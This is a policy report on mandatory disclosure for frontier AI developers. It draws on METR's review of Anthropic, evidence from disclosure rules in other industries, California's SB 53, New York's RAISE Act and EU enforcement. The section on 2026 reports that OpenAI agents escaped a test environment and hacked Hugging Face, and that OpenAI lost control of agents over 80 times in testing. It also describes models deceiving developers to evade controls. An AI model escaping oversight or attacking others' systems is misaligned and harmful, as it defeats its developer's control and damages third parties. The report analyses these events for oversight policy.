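METR also made its own estimate, using the access it had from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. By METR's rough and subjective estimate, AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October.

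Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check.

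The finding also reached the public without its caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only tasks with a clear right answer, and few outsiders had the evidence to judge how far it extends to other work.

The company's reason for the redactions is fair. If the details would speed up its competitors, publishing them could make the problem worse. But a regulator bound to secrecy could read the same evidence without passing it on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand documents and must protect trade secrets.

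METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout, and the company could decline individual requests for information. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. A company with more to hide would presumably not have invited METR in, so this success is weak evidence of what voluntary review would reveal elsewhere.

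### From disclosure to a changed model

Most of the changes after these disclosures were to other documents. METR's criticism of the February report was expected to lead to a corrected report, and the Index's questions about theft led to new security statements. Such changes help readers but don't by themselves make a model safer.

Anthropic also changed its position on whether it had met its own threshold. On 2 November 2026, in a filing required before a company sells shares to the public, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings three days later. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR's work may have hastened that decision, but Anthropic was already moving towards it before the findings came out. Anthropic also gave a different reason, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had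 observed in current ones.

The classifier gap is the closest example of a safety failure that a company disclosed and would then have to repair. But once Anthropic found the gap, it had a reason to close it whether or not it told anyone. Publication may have added some pressure, and it let other developers check their own filters for the same mistake. It is much harder to find a clear case where disclosure itself led a company to change a model or delay its release.

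Disclosure could also work while leaving little public trace. A developer that knows it will have to publish a bad test result may fix the model first, so outsiders would see only the good result. Neither the Index nor the training-summary grades would detect this. Researchers could look for it by comparing early and released versions of the same models, before and after a reporting duty took effect. They would need internal test results like those Anthropic showed METR, from several companies over several years.

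## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries?

US law has required companies to disclose information about their products since at least the 1906 food law, so researchers have had time to study whether disclosure changes what companies do. The results vary widely. Mines became safer, factories improved, but by less than they reported, and in one well-known case disclosure seems to have harmed patients.

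### How disclosure is supposed to work

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, describe an "action cycle" that connects the company disclosing information with the people using it. Four things have to happen:

1. Users receive the information when they can still use it.
2. They understand it.
3. They act differently because of it.
4. The company notices and responds in the way lawmakers wanted.

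A policy can fail at any of these steps. For illustration, if each step independently had an 80 percent chance of working, the whole cycle would work only 41 percent of the time.

The last step is easy to overlook. A food manufacturer may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales of a sugary cereal when customers are buying less because they read the label. Customers may also defeat the label's purpose, for example by switching to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat.

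A detailed study of eight American disclosure policies found that only two, company accounts and restaurant hygiene grades, had become a routine part of decisions by both those disclosing the information and those using it. Reports on toxic pollution, workplace chemicals, patient safety and factory closures had little influence on most of the people they were meant for.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

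In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant it inspected a letter-grade card to display in the window. The card meets the first three conditions unusually well, because a diner sees it at the door, knows what a C means and can eat somewhere else.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. They estimated that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. The fall in admissions was especially important because scores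 might have risen only because inspectors became more generous.

The hospital result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California a few years before grading began, so illness was already falling. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found the same apparent benefit, although none had changed its grading rules.

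The original calculation also relied on the false assumption that food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-borne illnesses were falling there, while other digestive disorders were rising. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen faster in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene throughout southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider that unlikely, since the benefit would have had to reach ten counties almost at once. They think reforms to egg production after the outbreak explain the fall much better. They also quote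 Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected calculation is "more trustworthy".

Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital result, it is harder to tell how much cleaner the kitchens became. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent when grading began to 83 percent by 2003. The grades gave restaurants a financial reason to score well, but LAist's *Why That 'A' Grade At Your Favorite Restaurant May Not Mean Much* reports that county health officials later acknowledged that restaurants with significant violations still received As.

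### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The evidence from American mines is stronger. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress then required companies that file reports with the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety violations in those reports. Anyone could already find these violations on a government website, but few people looked, and adding up the records of one company's mines took some work.

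Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by 151 of these companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, before and after the law. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13 percent. But coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

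Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 percent on average. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible.

The comparison is imperfect because the disaster may have put more public pressure on large listed companies than on other owners. To check this, the study looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference between the two groups. This makes public pressure a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

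The study shows that making information more prominent can change conduct even when the information is not new. But it doesn't show that disclosure can replace inspection. Government inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year, wrote the records that companies had to publish, and could fine the owner or close the mine. A comparable rule for AI would make developers publish the findings of the AI Office's own evaluations, rather than those of the developers' evaluations.

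### Improving the number instead of the outcome

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by a little under half between 1988 and 1999, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Part of the improvement was probably real. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that some chemical companies cut pollution before the public or the press had reacted. Chief executives had to sign the reports, and some said this made them pay attention to their total pollution for the first time. A duty to measure a danger can therefore change a company's conduct even if no outsider reads the result. This is a good argument for requiring AI developers to record their test results, provided that senior managers have to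 read them.

But the factories supplied the figures, chose their own methods of estimating them and faced no systematic audit. *Full Disclosure* describes "paper reductions", in which a company reported less pollution because it had changed its method or definitions. The reports also gave the weight of each chemical but not how toxic it was, so a factory could improve its total by using a smaller amount of something more dangerous. Other environmental laws became stricter in the same period, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the inventory itself reduced harm.

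Disclosed figures can be accurate and still mislead. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, first by hospital and then also by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the statisticians did, so a surgeon could improve their published rate by refusing the riskiest cases.

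The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are relatively healthy and 200 are very ill. Surgery kills 1 percent of the healthier patients and 10 percent of the very ill, but 20 percent of the very ill die without surgery.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 800 healthier patients | 8 | 8 |
| Deaths among the 200 very ill patients | 20 | 40 |
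| Published death rate for surgery | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Total deaths | 28 | 48 |

The published rate falls by almost two-thirds while 20 more people die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They included heart-attack patients who never had surgery, whom earlier, more favourable studies had left out. Compared with hospitals in other states, those in New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations, and on healthier patients. Very ill patients benefited from being more likely to reach teaching hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse overall. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002), a summary of the study, reports that sicker patients had substantially more heart failure and repeat heart attacks.

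In a separate survey that the researchers cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier patients for bypass surgery because of the report cards. The study covers only the first few years and assumes that care in the two states would otherwise have followed the national trend. The researchers mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals also took steps to improve.

### Duties that companies ignore and readers skip

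The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. In 2019 an independent review for the government estimated that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. The Act sets no fine for non-compliance. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish, but had never done so by then.

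The result is unsurprising because a company that ignored the duty lost very little. Even a company that complied gave its customers little to act on, because someone buying a shirt can't check a claim about a factory on another continent. The EU clearly improved on this by giving its training summaries for AI models a fixed template and backing them with a possible fine, but many of those summaries are missing too.

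The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem goes much deeper than enforcement. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argued that people face too many disclosures, from loan terms to medical consent forms, to read them all, and often could not use them if they did. In their view, lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks like action and costs the government little. They called the results a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote.

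*How Effective are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?* reviewed major American regulations from 2008 to 2013 and found that agencies seldom based disclosure rules on controlled tests of whether people understood the disclosures. One study in *Full Disclosure* found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the information on chemical safety sheets.

But the critique is mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success* replies that the right measure of success depends on a disclosure's aim. A document that hardly anyone reads has failed if it was meant to help each person choose well, but a few attentive readers may be enough to make companies improve, as the fund managers who sold mining shares suggest. The critique is therefore a serious objection to publishing long technical documents for the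 general public, but a much weaker one to sending them to engineers or officials.

### What inspections and audits add

Some of the best evidence on enforcement comes from California, where the state's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random in industries with many injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

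Inspections were assigned at random, so this result is more reliable than any from the disclosure studies above. But an inspector points out dangers, orders repairs and may impose a fine, and the study can't separate the effects of these actions.

Enforcement can also be expensive. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined American coal mines after inspectors cited them for a "flagrant" violation, which can carry a penalty of up to $220,000. Injuries fell by 20 percent, but miners' productivity fell by 6 percent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. This evidence is weaker than the Californian study because inspectors are likely to cite a mine when its safety is unusually bad, so some improvement might have followed anyway. The cost comparison also depends heavily on the value placed on an injury.

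An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what makes an auditor honest. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to report good news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen part of a group of 473 factories. In that part:

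- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most.

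The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether choosing auditors at random mattered more than checking their work. But comparable reports on similar factories became far more truthful once the factories no longer controlled the auditors' income. Factories also had a reason to respond to an honest report, because the regulator could punish those that broke the limit.

### Who could act on information about AI models?

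Whether the four conditions are met depends on the audience. The table applies them to the information that the AI Act and ordinary business practice currently provide.

| Audience | Receives | Understands | Can act by | Will the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The training summary | Often not | Changing chatbot, or suing | Mainly if people sue |
| Downstream providers | A description of abilities and limits | Usually | Changing supplier, or negotiating | Yes, if they are large customers |
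| Investors | Public documents and financial filings | In part | Selling shares, or questioning managers | Yes |
| Researchers | Public documents, and any model they can use | Usually | Publishing what they find | If others take it up |
| The AI Office | Technical documentation and test results, on request | If it has enough experts | Ordering changes, or imposing fines | Yes |

A letter grade for every chatbot would be much easier for the public to use than a technical document. But Los Angeles could grade restaurants because people broadly agreed on what a clean kitchen was and trusted the inspectors to judge it. Phillip Leslie, one of the economists behind the restaurant study, doubted that the approach would work for American health insurers, because their customers want different things and the insurers might change their behaviour to get a good grade on the wrong criteria (Stanford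 Graduate School of Business, 2005). Both concerns apply to AI models. A single grade would have to combine accuracy, privacy and the danger of misuse, and developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to get a good grade.

**Downstream providers** have a closer precedent in the chemical safety sheets. *Full Disclosure* judged that the sheets had little influence on workers' decisions but a moderate influence on manufacturers choosing a supplier. A company building a recruitment tool resembles the manufacturer because it employs people who can read the documents and loses money if the model fails. Developers can also respond faster than many industries, since they release new models every few months, while a carmaker may need three or four years to redesign a car. Disclosure is therefore most likely to work with downstream providers, at least for defects that business customers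 care about.

The mining study is encouraging, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to tell investors anything. Investors rely on what developers publish and on the rules for financial reports. If a company worth €500 billion lost 0.41 percent of its value, as the mining companies did, its shareholders would lose about €2 billion, enough for its managers to notice. But investors might not react that way to a worrying safety test. A danger order could close a mine, while a test showing that a model is good at hacking might even persuade some investors that its developer is ahead. Investors in an unlisted developer can ask for information privately, and have some reason to keep bad news quiet.

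AI researchers have precedents in the environmental groups that turned factory data into searchable maps and the community groups that studied mortgage lending. American banks have to publish data on their loans by race and neighbourhood, which community groups used to show discrimination and press banks to change. The banks paid most attention when they wanted to merge, because they then needed approval from a regulator that enforced federal lending rules. AI researchers can also use disclosures to criticise developers, but the public documents contain little about the most serious risks, and a developer can ignore a critical paper unless customers, courts or officials take it up.

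The AI Office is the only audience that can both see the test results and order a change. Disclosure to the Office is therefore ordinary supervision, and its success depends on whether the documents are true and whether anyone competent reads them. The Gujarat experiment is relevant to whether they are true. Under the Code of Practice, developers find their own outside evaluators. The Commission could instead assign evaluators at random from an approved list, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and repeat some of their tests. With so few developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, and conflicts of interest would be more common. But the common fund and the repeat tests would be possible even with a short list.

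### Harms that leave no record

The industries above had a great advantage over AI because injuries in mines, deaths after surgery and dirty kitchens are common enough to count. This lets diners, investors and regulators compare companies, and researchers can later check whether the policy worked.

The worst harms people fear from AI models, such as help with a biological weapon, may never have happened. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster and another has a 3 percent chance. Over ten years, the first has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster (0.99^10) and the second a 74 percent chance (0.97^10). If the risks are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that neither causes one, in which case customers would see no difference between their records even though the second developer is three times as dangerous.

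While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 percent improvement. A researcher studying a handful of AI developers and a harm that has not occurred would have no chance of measuring the effect of disclosure this way.

Without a record of harm, users have to rely on forecasts, which people find hard to use when the danger is unfamiliar. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. *Full Disclosure* calls it a notorious failure. People could not picture the threat, and even the highest level came with little advice beyond following the news. A public statement that a model poses a "moderate" biological risk would have much the same weakness.

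Weil and colleagues, who generally favour disclosure, advise governments to look for other tools when experts have not agreed on a measure, when the risk is hard to explain, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the system. They add that a ban may be better when people would respond so differently to disclosure that an unacceptable danger would remain, as with mercury in food. The first two conditions largely hold for severe misuse of AI models, and the third may also hold.

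Developers and regulators can partly replace the missing record with reports of smaller events. A developer could report attempted misuse that its filters stopped, or a model that escaped from a test environment without doing damage. These near misses happen more often than disasters, so they would reveal differences between companies sooner. But companies could easily hide them, and a company that looked for them carefully would appear worse than one that did not, much like a surgeon who accepted the sickest patients.

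The evidence for inspections is also hard to apply directly to AI models. Californian inspectors could compare a machine guard with a written standard, and Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke against a legal limit. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, so even an honest and well-paid auditor could misjudge it.

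## What happens where the law relies mainly on disclosure, as in California and New York?

California has come fairly close to what France, Germany and Italy proposed in their 2023 non-paper, although the EU itself chose a stricter law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 1 January 2027. Both laws are firmer than the non-paper because they allow penalties from the start, including for a company that breaks a safety plan it wrote itself.

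### What California's law requires

SB 53 regulates the developers of very large models, regardless of how the models are used. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts this with a Colorado law that focuses on high-risk uses. The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

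A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

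The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Discrimination falls outside this definition, as would most election interference.

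When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

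Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The Act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing this group. An engineer in another department who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

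Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and also to "comply with" them. Suppose a company's framework bars the release of a model that can break into defended networks until outside testers confirm that its filters work. If the company releases the model without that confirmation, the attorney general can sue without having to prove that anyone suffered harm or that the rule was a good one.

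This is a clever answer to the complaint about "untested norms". The state doesn't have to know how to make a model safe, because it enforces a standard chosen by the company that knows the model best. But this also gives the company a reason to promise less. If a company promises in its framework only to consider suitable precautions, releasing the model doesn't break that promise. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't set how strict the company has to be on any of them, so a developer could arguably comply by describing a very weak approach and following it.

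A company can also rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The Act can require a company to explain such a change, but not to keep the old promise.

In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A court settling such a dispute would have to interpret a sentence the defendant wrote, and companies with good lawyers will presumably write such sentences more carefully in future.

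### The stricter bill that California rejected

SB 53 is the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. According to another California State Assembly analysis, that bill would have prohibited developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. It would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 has neither requirement. Yoshua Bengio had supported SB 1047, which was much closer to the European Parliament's position than to that of the three governments.

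Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the experts' problem as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts proposed trusting companies to design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI,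 and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

The approach resembles the 2023 argument that lawmakers should gather information before writing safety rules. Its weak point in California is verification. The state receives summaries and can sue over false statements or broken promises, but SB 53 neither authorizes officials to test models nor requires companies to hire auditors. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

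### New York's law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

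The final version of New York's RAISE Act copies California's two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Davis Polk explains that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, so New York will also enforce a company's own promises. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

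New York's Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, write detailed rules. California's law has no equivalent. If the office uses this power to specify what an adequate framework contains, the Act could become considerably stricter than its text suggests, but this won't be clear until some time after January.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order can't do it alone. Eleven months later, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and Illinois had passed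 a similar law.

### How the laws compare

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add other models |
| Duty to mitigate | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
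| Regulator's access | Summaries and incident reports; no right to test models | Disclosures and incident reports, with further rules possible | Documents on request, and access to evaluate the model |
| Power to restrict a model | None in the Act | None in the Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

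For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove 300 violations to reach the same amount. Even for a company that just meets the law's revenue test, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A penalty that small matters mainly because of the publicity and the lawsuit that come with it.

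### Few models may be large enough

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

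California's law requires Anthropic to have a framework if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the 10^26 threshold. But the framework has to cover only models above the threshold, and only those models need a report at release. The law therefore seems to have required neither for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic published safety documents for its models anyway, but doing so is voluntary for models below the threshold, and the company could stop. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under the Act, however capable its models were.

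"Most" could include many small, cheap models that nobody expected the law to cover. Kaplan also didn't say how far below the threshold the larger ones were. Some may have been above 10^25, which would put them in the EU's upper tier.

Earlier research had warned of the opposite problem, that too many models would exceed the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold or cope with a large number of models. Both problems can occur together, since the total may grow as more companies train large models, while the most efficient developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The forecast totals will be too high, though, if the estimates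 behind them were too high.

A compute threshold can become outdated quickly as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months, so setting the threshold there instead of at 10^26 would delay the problem by a little over a year.

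*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommended using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and updating the threshold and adding other measures over time. The European Commission can do both without a new law, but California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change the definition in the state's law. Newsom signed that law even though it uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, which he had faulted for concentrating on the largest models.

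### What happened in 2026

The first big test of California's SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that exposes another company's data without hurting anyone can easily fall outside all four.

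The law therefore did not require reports of the near misses that could have warned officials before a disaster. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that the governor should have kept the original bill. He has a point, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, even if no harm followed.

OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen the law it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security and reach confidential data, and it wanted stronger protection against models that evade a developer's controls. By then, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework.

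California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

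The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That is very close to the conduct SB 53 was written to punish, but the caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, much older laws that apply to any business. SB 53 may still matter, since the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The older laws also allow remedies beyond a $1 million fine. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

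OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had since published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet tested the allegations.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, the frameworks and reports published under SB 53 had given the public little idea of the scale of the problem. Even investigators with subpoenas struggled to get information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it had received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office had already announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California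 Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain).

### The same companies face both laws

It is hard to tell whether California's or Europe's approach makes models safer by comparing their records, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face both laws and usually offer the same models in the US and Europe. A company that sets up better testing to satisfy the AI Office will normally use it for its American customers too. If its models then cause fewer incidents, California's law will look more effective than it is. Likewise, a promise that a company makes in its Californian framework may also protect people in Europe.

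The dates also do little to isolate the effect of California's law, because it took effect after the EU's duties began but before the EU's fines did, and the models were changing every few months.

Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are a better comparison, because the EU's upper tier covers them and SB 53 doesn't. A researcher could check whether the same company tests these models less thoroughly than its larger ones, or releases them in the United States first. A difference would be hard to interpret, because a company has good reasons to be more careful with a more powerful model. The researcher would also need to know each model's training compute, which the largest developers seldom publish.

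## Have the EU's obligations been enforced, and with what effect?

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of information requests. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had sent requests to more than 30 companies and publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. It had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations under its new powers, or fines.

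The Commission may have taken steps it hasn't announced, and it has to keep much of what companies tell it confidential. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what officials asked for, much less about what companies provided, and very little about whether any company made a model safer as a result.

### Access to Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let only selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies use Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the British AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, while European authorities had very little insight into it.

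The Commission, too, wanted access to Mythos. The duties on systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet compel a company to open a model for inspection. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided a question about whether it had requested access.

Anthropic also declined an invitation to discuss the model with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told MEPs at a hearing on 6 May that she hoped Anthropic would keep to the Code of Practice it had signed. She had little power at the time to make it do so.

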